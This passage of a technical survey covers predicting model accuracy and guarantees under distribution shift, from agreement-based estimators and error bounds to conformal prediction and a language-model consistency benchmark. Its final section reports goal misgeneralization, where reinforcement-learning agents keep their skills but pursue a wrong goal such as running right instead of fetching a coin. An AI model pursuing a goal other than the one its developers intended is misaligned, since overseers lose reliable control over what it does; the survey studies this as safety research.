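The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so any method that gives the right answer in one must be wrong in the other. Testing more patients without diagnosing them would not help. As *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, extra unlabelled inputs allow a more precise estimate of the input distribution but provide no information about how the labels arise.

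Some shifts are invisible in unlabelled data. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the inputs stay the same but random errors corrupt the labels. If a two-class network is 90% accurate and a random 20% of the labels flip, its measured accuracy falls to 74%. Its confidence and its agreement with other networks don't change, so ATC would still estimate 90%. The agreement method would too, and its points would lie exactly on a line with slope 1. Checking that agreement rates fall on a line is a useful test, but passing it doesn't prove that the estimate is right.

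### A bound that needs one assumption

Estimates that are accurate on average can still be badly wrong for a particular shift. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore looked for an upper limit on the error rate. For a network $f$ and another classifier $g$, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

$$\Delta(f,g) = P_{D'}(f \neq g) - P_D(f \neq g)$$

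If $g$ is the true labelling rule $y^*$, each disagreement is an error, so $\Delta(f,y^*)$ is exactly the increase in error rate from ID to OOD data. Nobody can compute it without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg instead train a critic, a simple linear classifier on the network's features or outputs, to agree with $f$ on ID data and disagree with it on OOD data. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

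$$R_{D'}(f) \leq \hat{R}_D(f) + \hat{\Delta}(f,g) + \sqrt{\frac{(n + 4n')\ln(1/\delta)}{2nn'}}$$

where $R$ is the error rate, hats mark values measured on samples, and $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of ID and OOD examples.

Suppose a network has a 10% ID error rate and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of ID and 25% of OOD examples. With 10,000 examples of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is 3.4 points. The OOD error rate is then at most $10 + (25 - 3) + 3.4 = 35.4\%$. With only 68 OOD examples, as in some of the tests, the last term would be almost 19 points.

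The table gives results on 11 image datasets and leaves out networks trained to make ID and OOD features indistinguishable. A predicted error rate counts as safe if the true rate was no higher.

| Method | Average error (points) | Safe predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Bound, critic on the network's features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Bound, critic on the network's outputs | 15.0 | 99% |
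| The same without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

ATC's estimates were closest to the true error rate on average, but 70% of them overestimated accuracy, by an average of 8.4 points. The bound almost always held, though it was often too pessimistic to be informative.

The word "almost" in the paper's title refers to the assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. Evidence for it therefore comes from the bound's record on past shifts. The assumption fails in the label-noise example, where the inputs don't change and so no critic can have a large discrepancy. Still, it is explicit enough to predict some failures. Training that makes ID and OOD features indistinguishable also prevents a critic from separating them, and for such networks the bound on the outputs was safe in only 75% of cases, compared with 18% for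 ATC.

### ODP-Bench

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 10 methods on 29 OOD datasets using 1,444 trained models. Earlier comparisons covered few kinds of natural shift. The study counted a method as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between the models' predicted scores and their true accuracies exceeded 0.7. Agreement was effective on 20 of the datasets and ATC on 19. COTT, which compares predicted labels on the new data with true ID labels, was effective on 18.

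| OOD dataset | What changes | ATC | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNetV2 | Data collection | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| FMoW | Year and region | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| iWildCam | Cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Terra Incognita | Cameras | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| CelebA, blond men | Subpopulation | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
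| CheXpert, sick women | Subpopulation | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

Nine of the ten methods were effective on the CIFAR corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often, but none was effective on the two camera-trap datasets or on CelebA. On CelebA, networks learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently label blond men as not blond, so high confidence does not indicate accuracy. The methods worked well when Yu and colleagues evaluated them on single classes of PACS, which are subpopulations without such a strong spurious correlation.

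These correlations measure only how well a method ranks models. A method that overestimated every accuracy by 20 points would still have a correlation of 1. Conversely, the low correlation for agreement on Camelyon17 doesn't contradict the moderate average error that Baek and colleagues found there. High correlations are also easy to achieve on shifts where models' ID and OOD accuracies fall close to a line. If the fitted slope is positive, ALine-S ranks models in exactly the order of their ID accuracies, so its unlabelled data add nothing to the ranking.

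### Fine-tuned foundation models

The agreement method needs networks that make sufficiently different mistakes on new data. Networks fine-tuned briefly from the same pretrained weights may make mistakes that are too similar. If they agree almost as often OOD as ID, the agreement line lies near the diagonal and the method underestimates the drop in accuracy.

In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of varying the fine-tuning runs: starting the last layer from different random weights, changing the order of the training data, and training on different subsets. Only different starting weights reliably made the accuracy and agreement lines match. For CLIP models tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy with different starting weights,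 37% with different data orders and 36% with different subsets.

Combining several base models also worked for language tasks. With fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models, ALine-D's error in predicting question-answering scores on Amazon reviews was 3.6% of the true value, compared with 24% for ATC. ATC remained better on ImageNetV2, with an error of 3.0% against ALine-D's 8.4%. These comparisons leave out shifts with a weak agreement line. The method was also unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, and Saxena and colleagues advise deployers not to rely on it alone. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which is a further reason for caution because shared mistakes count as agreement.

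### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimators have improved on some shifts. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses a network's raw outputs, because converting them to probabilities discards some information. It learns which regions of the output space contain mostly correct predictions. On one shift in Amazon reviews, its estimation error was 1.0 point, compared with 5.9 for ATC, but on corrupted CIFAR-10 images its error was 4.2 points, compared with 2.3 for ATC.

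*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reweights the ID data to match selected statistics of the new inputs while changing the distribution as little as possible. It reports error estimates 30–70% better than earlier methods, but the method still requires part of the relation between inputs and labels to stay fixed. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most estimators assume that only the inputs change.

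Mohammad and Younis (2026) found in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* that some vision-language models were misled by text pasted on a photograph that denied a visible object was there, and that their confidence did not fall much. These models' average confidence was 0.86 with the text, compared with 0.94 on ordinary images. Choosing a model by confidence could therefore lead to an error rate more than 40 points above the best candidate's.

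Their alternative method measures how much each misleading cue raises a model's error on edited ID images, multiplies this by the estimated share of new questions on which the cue misleads, and adds the result to the ID error. On new images from two collections where most questions were misleading, choosing the model with the lowest score gave an error rate of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% when choosing by ID error. The method gave no clear gain on a third collection. It needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples to calibrate its cue detector, and its scores are better for choosing a model than for estimating the model's error rate.

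### Forecasts and the price of a measurement

Agreement rates and confidences can be measured on new inputs without labels, but predicting accuracy from them assumes that a relation seen on past benchmarks will hold again. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound is guaranteed only if its assumption holds, and unlabelled data can't establish that it does.

A small random sample of labelled OOD examples can measure accuracy directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 labels determine accuracy on the new distribution to within 4.3 points with 95% confidence, whatever the shift. With 100 labels the margin is 13.6 points, but the average error is at most about 4 points, less than ATC's 6.7 in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests. A hospital that can have 100 new scans read therefore has good reason to do so before relying on an estimate made without labels. Such estimates are more useful when labels arrive late, as with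 a diagnosis that takes months to confirm, or when there are too many sites to label and someone has to decide which to check first.

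## How guarantees degrade under natural shift

A random labelled sample from the new distribution gives a guarantee because it makes the i.i.d. assumption true again. Without such a sample, a guarantee requires some other assumption about the shift. For example, one can assume that the old and new distributions are close, that models' accuracies on the two distributions follow a known linear relationship, that new domains are random draws from the same population as the old ones, or that certain causal mechanisms stay fixed.

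### What a guarantee specifies

An accuracy guarantee specifies which models and distributions it covers, how likely it is to hold, and whether it bounds an average or a worst case. Hoeffding's inequality covers any model chosen before seeing the test set, but only on the distribution the test set was drawn from. At the 95% level, the bound holds for at least 95% of possible test sets, and it applies to the average error over inputs, not the error on any particular input.

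The accuracy-on-the-line conjecture of Miller and colleagues has a different scope. It covers models trained by ERM, for particular pairs of distributions. It also concerns average accuracy, but has no probability attached.

To hold under a shift, a guarantee has to cover more distributions than the one the test set came from. It can't cover every possible distribution, so it needs an assumption about the shift. Its value depends on how tight the resulting bound is and whether anyone can check the assumption.

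### Bounds from the distance between distributions

The classical approach is to cover every distribution within a given distance of the training distribution. The standard bounds for two classes come from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Write $r(x)$ and $r'(x)$ for the probability that input $x$ has the positive label under $D$ and under $D'$. For any classifier $f$,

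$$R_{D'}(f) \leq R_D(f) + d_1(D, D') + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_D|r - r'|,\ \mathbb{E}_{D'}|r - r'|\big\}$$

The first term on the right is the ID error rate. The term $d_1$ is twice the total variation distance between the two input distributions. The last term measures how much the labelling rule changes and is zero under covariate shift.

The distance term is usually far too large. Suppose the inputs form a Gaussian cloud whose centre moves by one standard deviation in a single direction. The total variation distance is then 0.383 and $d_1$ is twice that, so the bound allows the error rate to rise by 77 percentage points. Yet if neither the labels nor the classifier depends on that direction, the error rate doesn't change. The bound would still hold with half of $d_1$, because error rates lie between 0 and 1. But even then, the centre could move by only an eighth of a standard deviation before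 the allowed rise exceeded five points.

Ben-David and colleagues add that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Their main bound replaces it with a distance that counts only disagreements between classifiers in some class $\mathcal{H}$, such as the linear classifiers on a network's features:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}} = \max_{g,h \in \mathcal{H}} \big|P_D(g \neq h) - P_{D'}(g \neq h)\big|$$

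They define the distance as twice this quantity and halve it again in the bound. Let $h^*$ be the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest combined error rate on the two distributions, and let $\lambda = R_D(h^*) + R_{D'}(h^*)$. Then, for any $f$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

$$R_{D'}(f) \leq R_{D'}(h^*) + P_{D'}(f \neq h^*) \leq R_{D'}(h^*) + P_D(f \neq h^*) + d_{\mathcal{H}} \leq R_D(f) + d_{\mathcal{H}} + \lambda$$

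The first step holds because $f$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. The next step uses the definition of $d_{\mathcal{H}}$, and the last holds because two classifiers can disagree only where at least one is wrong.

With $m$ unlabelled examples from each distribution, one can estimate $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ by $\hat{d}_{\mathcal{H}}$. The bound then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ in the form

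$$R_{D'}(f) \leq R_D(f) + \hat{d}_{\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2k\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda$$

where $k$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way.

Suppose a tumour detector has an ID error rate of 5% and is a linear classifier on 512 features, a class with a VC dimension of 513. With 10,000 unlabelled patches from the old hospitals and 10,000 from the new one, the square-root term is about 4, or 400 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 127 million patches from the old hospitals and as many from the new one.

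Unlimited data wouldn't make the bound useful either. Suppose a linear classifier can distinguish the new hospital's patches from the old ones with 95% accuracy because the stain is different. That classifier and one that always predicts "tumour" disagree at different rates on the two sets, which makes $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ at least 0.90. The bound on the detector's error rate is then at least 95%, before adding $\lambda$. The bound is this high even if the detector ignores the stain, because it has to hold for every classifier in the class, including those that rely on the stain.

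The term $\lambda$ raises a different problem, because measuring it requires labels from the new distribution. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) gives a two-dimensional example of why it can't be ignored. A flexible network maps old and new inputs onto the same features but swaps the classes of the new ones. The ID error and the distance between the features are both zero, yet every prediction on the new data is wrong, so all of the OOD error is in $\lambda$. Restricting the network to linear maps prevents the swap. In the paper's experiments with digits, making the feature-producing part of the network too deep increased OOD error by 19.8% on one shift and 8.8% on another, compared with the best depth.

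The theory is more useful as a guide to training. It can help researchers choose how much weight to give a few labelled examples from the new distribution relative to the plentiful old ones. On product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues found that intermediate weights worked better than using either set alone or weighting all examples equally.

### A wide band and a narrow line

Bounds based on the distance between distributions allow OOD accuracy to fall anywhere within a band around ID accuracy, but Miller and colleagues found that models cluster tightly around a line some way from where the two accuracies are equal.

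A better distance wouldn't solve this. On the line with slope 0.7 and intercept zero from the earlier example, the largest gap between ID and OOD accuracy is 8.5 points, so a single distance that covers every model on that line must be at least 8.5 points. For a model with 99% ID accuracy, a distance of 8.5 points would allow an OOD error rate from 0 to 9.5%, while the line gives 5.2%. For a model with 99.99% ID accuracy, it would allow an error rate of up to about 8.5%, while the line gives about 0.5%.

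The band is wide partly because it must cover every classifier in a class and every labelling rule that fits the assumptions. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that real labels are never chosen to defeat a particular network, since the network would otherwise have an accuracy of exactly zero. To compute their bound, described earlier, they therefore search only for a critic that disagrees with the deployed network.

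This makes the bound much tighter, but also dependent on how well the search works. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that a poorly chosen training loss can produce a critic that disagrees too little. The bound is then lower than it should be, possibly lower than the true error rate, and a user could mistake a failed search for evidence that the network is accurate.

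### Turning the line into a certificate

Since the line is so much narrower than the band, it is tempting to use it as a guarantee:

1. A test set certifies the model's ID accuracy.
2. The shift follows a known line.
3. The model belongs to the population of models that set the line.
4. Therefore the line certifies the model's OOD accuracy.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "follows a line" includes a stated tolerance. The certified ID accuracy is the least troublesome part because it adds little uncertainty. A model that classifies 9,900 of 10,000 test images correctly has a true ID accuracy between 98.8% and 99.2%, with 95% confidence. On the line with slope 0.7, this range corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 94.3% to 95.4%. This calculation assumes that the test images are independent, which is doubtful for thousands of patches cut from a few slides.

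The claim that the shift follows a known line is much harder to support. Fitting a line requires labelled OOD data, which could also be used to test the new model directly, so the argument is most useful when the line comes from somewhere else, such as last year's satellite images or another hospital. But lines differ between shifts. Among the four closely fitting natural and synthetic shifts whose accuracy lines Baek and colleagues reported, a model with 95% ID accuracy would have an OOD accuracy of 83.6% on CIFAR-10.2 and 92.0% on the satellite images, so knowing only that some line holds leaves OOD accuracy uncertain by more than eight points.

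Small changes in the data can also determine whether the trend is linear. Miller and colleagues found that the trend was more linear on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 for every image corruption they compared. They also found a less regular trend on a version of iWildCam with a different split of the ID photographs between training and testing.

For similar reasons, a developer can't be sure that a new model belongs to the right population. Networks trained only on ImageNet follow a separate line on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues found that two CLIP models fell between that line and the usual one. Changing the pretraining data may therefore move a model off the line, and the developer can't detect this from ID accuracy alone. For the tumour detectors on Camelyon17, ID accuracy was a very poor predictor of OOD accuracy.

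This premise would have a statistical basis if the new model were exchangeable with earlier ones, meaning that their order carried no information. With 199 earlier models, the new one would then have at most a 1 in 200 chance of being strictly farther from a fixed line than all the others. But people usually want a certificate for a model that is more accurate than its predecessors or trained in a new way, and such a model is not exchangeable with them.

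The argument therefore provides a prediction rather than a guarantee. The probability of error is known for the ID part, but the reliability of the rest depends on how closely past shifts and models resemble the present ones. Even a correct prediction would cover only average accuracy, which can hide large subsets of the data where the trend reverses.

### The price of one error in a thousand

Some uses require much lower error rates than the benchmarks measure. Suppose a deployed classifier may make at most one error in 1,000 on the new data, and its OOD and ID accuracies, on the probit scale, follow the line with slope 0.7 and intercept zero. An accuracy of 99.9% has a probit value of 3.09, so the ID probit value must be at least 3.09/0.7 = 4.41, which corresponds to an ID error rate of at most about 5 in a million.

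Demonstrating such a rate takes the fewest tests when none of them produces an error. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of no errors in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $n \approx \ln 20 / p$, or about 592,000 tests for an error rate of 5 in a million. Hoeffding's inequality is so loose for rare errors that it would require about 59 billion. The table compares this with testing directly on the new data.

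| Permitted OOD error rate | ID error rate required by the line | Error-free ID tests needed | Error-free OOD tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.044% | 6,700 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 5 in a million | 592,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 5 in 100 million | 56 million | 30,000 |

For an error rate of 0.1%, inferring OOD accuracy from ID accuracy takes almost 200 times as many tests as measuring it directly, and the inference is valid only if the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy holds.

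These figures come from extrapolating the line far beyond the accuracies at which anyone has measured it, and they are very sensitive to the slope. The required ID error rate is 19 in a million with a slope of 0.75, but 1 in a million with a slope of 0.65. The line may also bend at low error rates. If 0.2% of the new images showed animals that no training image contained, every model might misclassify them, and no improvement in ID accuracy would bring the OOD error rate down to 0.1%. Yet those images would lower the accuracy of a typical benchmark model by at most 0.2 points, too little to notice on a test set of 10,000 images. Finally, a test set with one wrong label in 10,000 can't be used to confirm an error rate of 5 in a million.

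### Guarantees for a random new domain

If data come from many hospitals, one can treat the hospitals themselves as a random sample. A guarantee can then cover an untested hospital, provided it comes from the same population.

For a finished model, the calculation is the same as for error-free tests. Suppose a detector meets its target accuracy at every hospital in a random sample that played no part in its training, with enough patches from each to be sure of the result. If the sample has five hospitals, up to 45% of all hospitals could still fall short of the target, at 95% confidence, and more patches from the same five would not lower that limit. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 hospitals, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

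Training a model to work in new domains is harder, because the training procedure can choose a model that happens to suit the sampled domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, determine how many domains are needed to learn a classifier whose error rate is at most $\tau$ in all but a small share of domains. They assume nothing about how the domains are related except that some classifier in the class $\mathcal{H}$ has an error rate a certain margin below $\tau$ in every domain.

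ERM can fail even in this favourable case. Suppose one classifier has an error rate of 30% in every domain, while a second makes no errors in half the domains and has an error rate of 50% in the others. ERM selects the second because its average error rate is 25%. Dwork and colleagues instead minimize the highest error rate in any training domain, which selects the first.

The number of domains needed depends on a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension. Take a set of domains and divide it into two groups. If, for every such division, some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ has an error rate below $\tau - \alpha$ throughout one group and above $\tau$ throughout the other, then $\mathcal{H}$ shatters the set. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that $\mathcal{H}$ shatters. When it is large, good results in the sampled domains leave open many patterns of failure in the rest.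 With $n$ sampled domains, the share of domains where the chosen classifier exceeds $\tau$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

$$\frac{d\,(\ln n)^2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors, for a slightly enlarged family of domains and a stricter error threshold. The domain shattering dimension is at most of order $k\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $k$ is the VC dimension. It can be much smaller, and is 1 if all the domains are sufficiently similar.

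The result is hard to use for numerical guarantees because the theorem doesn't specify its constant and the dimension is difficult to compute. If the constant were 1 and the dimension 10, limiting failures to a tenth of domains would take about 8,000 domains.

The theorem also replaces the assumption that examples are i.i.d. with the assumption that domains are. The problem that motivated Dwork and colleagues was bringing research from well-funded medical centres to remote communities. But if only those centres supply data, they aren't a random sample of the places where the model will be used, so the theorem doesn't apply to the remote clinics.

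Quantile risk minimization, which Eastwood, Robey and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets the user decide how many domains a model should serve well. If $R^e(f)$ is the risk in domain $e$, the method looks for the model with the smallest $t$ such that

$$P_e\big(R^e(f) \leq t\big) \geq q$$

For $q = 0.9$, the model's risk is at or below this value in 90% of domains. In the two-classifier example, the 90% quantile is 30% for the consistent classifier and 50% for the uneven one, so the method picks the consistent one. With $q = 0.4$, it picks the uneven one. The approach makes this choice explicit, but it relies on randomly sampled domains, and five domains provide very little information about a 90% quantile.

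These guarantees take for granted that each domain supplies enough examples. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, concludes that the number needed per domain falls as the number of domains grows, but never below a fixed minimum. The proof has a gap, because it treats one shared model as fitting the training domains at least as well as separate models fitted to each of them, when the reverse is true. Its generalization bound also contains a term for the distance between the training and new domains that no amount of training data removes. The same kind of term appears in the companion paper on small samples, Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*

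### Worst cases from a causal diagram

Knowledge of how the data arise can replace a large sample of domains. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows show which variables influence which. The user also marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ in the new domain. The method searches the causal models consistent with the diagram and the training data for the one in which a given classifier has the highest risk in the new domain, and that risk is the guarantee.

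The paper uses a small example to show why the diagram matters. Ten binary causes and a hidden factor determine the label $Y$. The hidden factor also influences a variable $W$, whose noise differs between domains. Another variable $Z$, an effect of $Y$, copies $Y$ 90% of the time and copies $W$ otherwise. The table gives the error rates of three classifiers.

| Variables used | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | New domain |
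|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier that uses $W$ does best on average in training but is little better than guessing in the new domain. The causal classifier has the same error rate everywhere, but that rate is five times that of the classifier that uses only $Z$. Neither ERM nor a preference for causes would select $Z$. Its advantage comes from the assumption, which the diagram makes explicit, that the mechanism that produces $Z$ stays the same.

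The guarantee covers every new domain that fits the causal diagram, so it doesn't require domains to be random draws. But more data from the training domains can't be used to determine how a mechanism will behave where it has changed, so the worst case may remain far from the typical one. The guarantee's weakness is that it depends on a credible diagram, which an expert may be able to draw for a table of medical measurements, but which nobody knows how to draw for the pixels of a photograph.

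### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of one and guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, say 90%. The method scores how badly a label fits an input, for instance as one minus the network's probability for that label. With 999 labelled calibration examples, it uses the 900th smallest score among the correct labels as a threshold. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

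If all 1,000 examples are i.i.d., the new example's score is equally likely to take any rank among their scores, so it is within the threshold with probability at least 90%. This holds for any network, although a poor network produces large, uninformative prediction sets.

A change in the proportion of daytime and night-time photographs can break the coverage guarantee. Suppose 90% of the calibration photographs show daytime scenes, and the prediction sets contain the correct label for 93.3% of daytime and 60% of night-time photographs. Overall coverage is 90%, as promised. If half the photographs in deployment are taken at night, coverage falls to about 77%.

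Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift. They weight each calibration example by its input's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. In this case, each night-time photograph would count nine times as much as a daytime one, which raises the threshold until the weighted coverage is 90%. The guarantee holds exactly only if these ratios are exact, and in practice they have to be estimated. The old data must also include every kind of new input, because no weighting can represent night-time photographs if the calibration set contains none.

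Without the covariate shift assumption, coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new joint distributions of inputs and labels. When that distance is close to 1, as in the Gaussian example with 100,000 dimensions, no useful guarantee remains.

Estimates can also be calibrated on past shifts instead of past examples. Rosenfeld and Garg tried a version of this with existing estimates of OOD accuracy, most of which were too optimistic. They adjusted each method so that a chosen share of its predictions on all but one of their datasets were not too optimistic, then applied it to the remaining dataset. There, the adjusted methods fell slightly short of the chosen share, and their average errors were larger than those of Rosenfeld and Garg's own bound. The original estimates were also most over-optimistic where the true error was highest, so a correction learned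 from mild shifts is likely to be too small for a severe one.

### Accuracy and consistency

Even with a valid guarantee of 97% average accuracy, a user can't know whether a model that has just completed a task will complete it again, or complete a slightly different version. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures this consistency in 18 recent language models. Its benchmark has 544 short questions that people generally find easy, such as counting the mugs that aren't steaming in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four variants that differ in names, clause order or visual details but require the same reasoning.

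Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that the model gets all 16 answers right, four for each question in a family. The table gives the results for three of the models.

| Model | Single answers correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single tries correctly, but on average they got all 16 tries right for only 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by 6.6 points in single-try accuracy, but by 29.4 points in the share of families they got right on all 16 tries. Refusals account for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall.

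Some decline is inevitable when a score requires 16 correct answers. If the five best models made errors independently at their average rate, they would get all 16 answers right for about 60% of families. If they always got a given question right or always got it wrong, independently of the others in its family, the figure would be about 88%. The measured figure of 85.8% is close to the second estimate, so the best models answer repeated questions fairly consistently and lose most of their points on particular variants. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from answers that changed between tries.

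Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered incorrectly, so the benchmark doesn't estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy tasks. Individual raters answered 90.8% of the families' original questions correctly, even after the team removed questions that fewer than three of four raters could solve. The study didn't measure whether people are consistent across variants.

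The variants are a very mild shift, and the models handled it well by the usual measure. Among the 12 best models, the rate of getting four answers out of four right differed by at most 4.5 points between original questions and variants. But a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models made any error, it failed on just one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. Testing a model on the original questions would therefore have predicted its average accuracy on the variants quite well, but given little indication of which variants it would get wrong.

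## Learned goals and safety behaviour under shift

Accuracy on the line, and any certificate built on it, concerns the share of answers that match a label. Guarantees of alignment, meaning that an AI system does what its developers intend, involve other properties, such as what goal a model will pursue in a new situation, whether the model that scores its outputs will still judge them correctly, and whether a filter for harmful text will still catch harm.

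### The case for extrapolating

Optimists argue that empirical findings in machine learning often extend to much larger systems. They accept that large models have acquired some abilities abruptly, which limits prediction from current trends, but they think many findings hold across such jumps. Because machine learning has a short record to extrapolate from, they also appeal to biology, where findings have carried over between very different organisms. For example, researchers deciphered much of the genetic code using extracts from bacteria, and the code is almost the same in humans.

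On this view, a reliable trend gives researchers structure to work with, which can make a seemingly hopeless problem merely laborious. Proponents don't rely on testing outputs alone, because a model could behave well in training for reasons that won't hold later, and its outputs would not reveal this. They expect better interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to show those reasons.

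One objection is that it is easier to pick out successful extrapolations afterwards than to predict which findings will carry over. For example, someone who had studied only bacteria might infer that humans reproduce by dividing in two.

The optimistic argument is also about findings that hold for many networks, and it doesn't imply that one network's behaviour will carry over to new data. If networks generally learn whichever useful feature is easiest to learn, that finding could also apply very broadly, and it would predict some failures as well as successes.

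### An agent that kept its skill but not its goal

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts in an environment, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent's skill can carry over to a new environment even when its goal does not.

Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They found similar behaviour in three other games.

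| Game | Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Runs to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Goes to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually goes to the gem (89%) |
| Keys and chests, with reward only for opening chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Tends to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

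The OOD score alone can make this failure look like partial success. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got the coin in 59.1% of levels when the coin's position was random. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often in the way. Better survival skills could explain the 3.6-point difference, and the trained agent kept going when it missed a coin.

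Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. The first explanation is that the agent pursues some reward function $R$, and the second is that it follows some fixed policy $d$ that isn't directed at any goal. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability, averaged over the possible goals or policies with prior weights $\eta$:

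$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. This means the agent does badly, but its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of a wrong goal than like aimless action. Langosco and colleagues computed these probabilities only in a small grid world. In the other games they inferred the goal from behaviour that other goals might also explain. For instance, the CoinRun agent could have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, although further tests supported "move right".

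Langosco and colleagues point out that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an agent that has lost its skills can only cause accidents.

### Why training reward can't separate the two goals

Let $R$ be the reward for collecting the coin and $R'$ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels, these are the same event. Every policy $\pi$ therefore has

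$$\mathbb{E}_D[R(\pi)] = \mathbb{E}_D[R'(\pi)]$$

Testing an agent on training levels, or on held-out levels from the same distribution, cannot show which goal it has learned, however many levels are used. This is the same underspecification problem as in the tumour detectors, but it concerns goals rather than visual features. Langosco and colleagues expect the learned goal to depend on which goal is easier to learn, for example because it uses simpler features or provides more frequent feedback.

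Now suppose that a share $p$ of the training levels have a randomly placed coin, and that an agent running to the end hits such a coin with probability $b$. If both agents always survive, the coin-seeker succeeds in every level and the end-seeker in a share

$$(1-p) + pb$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $b = 0.555$, the end-seeker collects 99.1% of the coins, 0.9 points short of a perfect score. By Hoeffding's inequality, it would take about 23,000 test levels to measure a success rate to within 0.9 points. But Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved goal generalization. A difference that is hard to detect in a test score can still matter in training, because it affects the agent over millions of steps.

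The training levels already varied a great deal, but only in their layout and obstacles, which made the agent's skills robust without affecting its goal. Varying the coin's position helped, even without covering every position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. The maze required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within a region in the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

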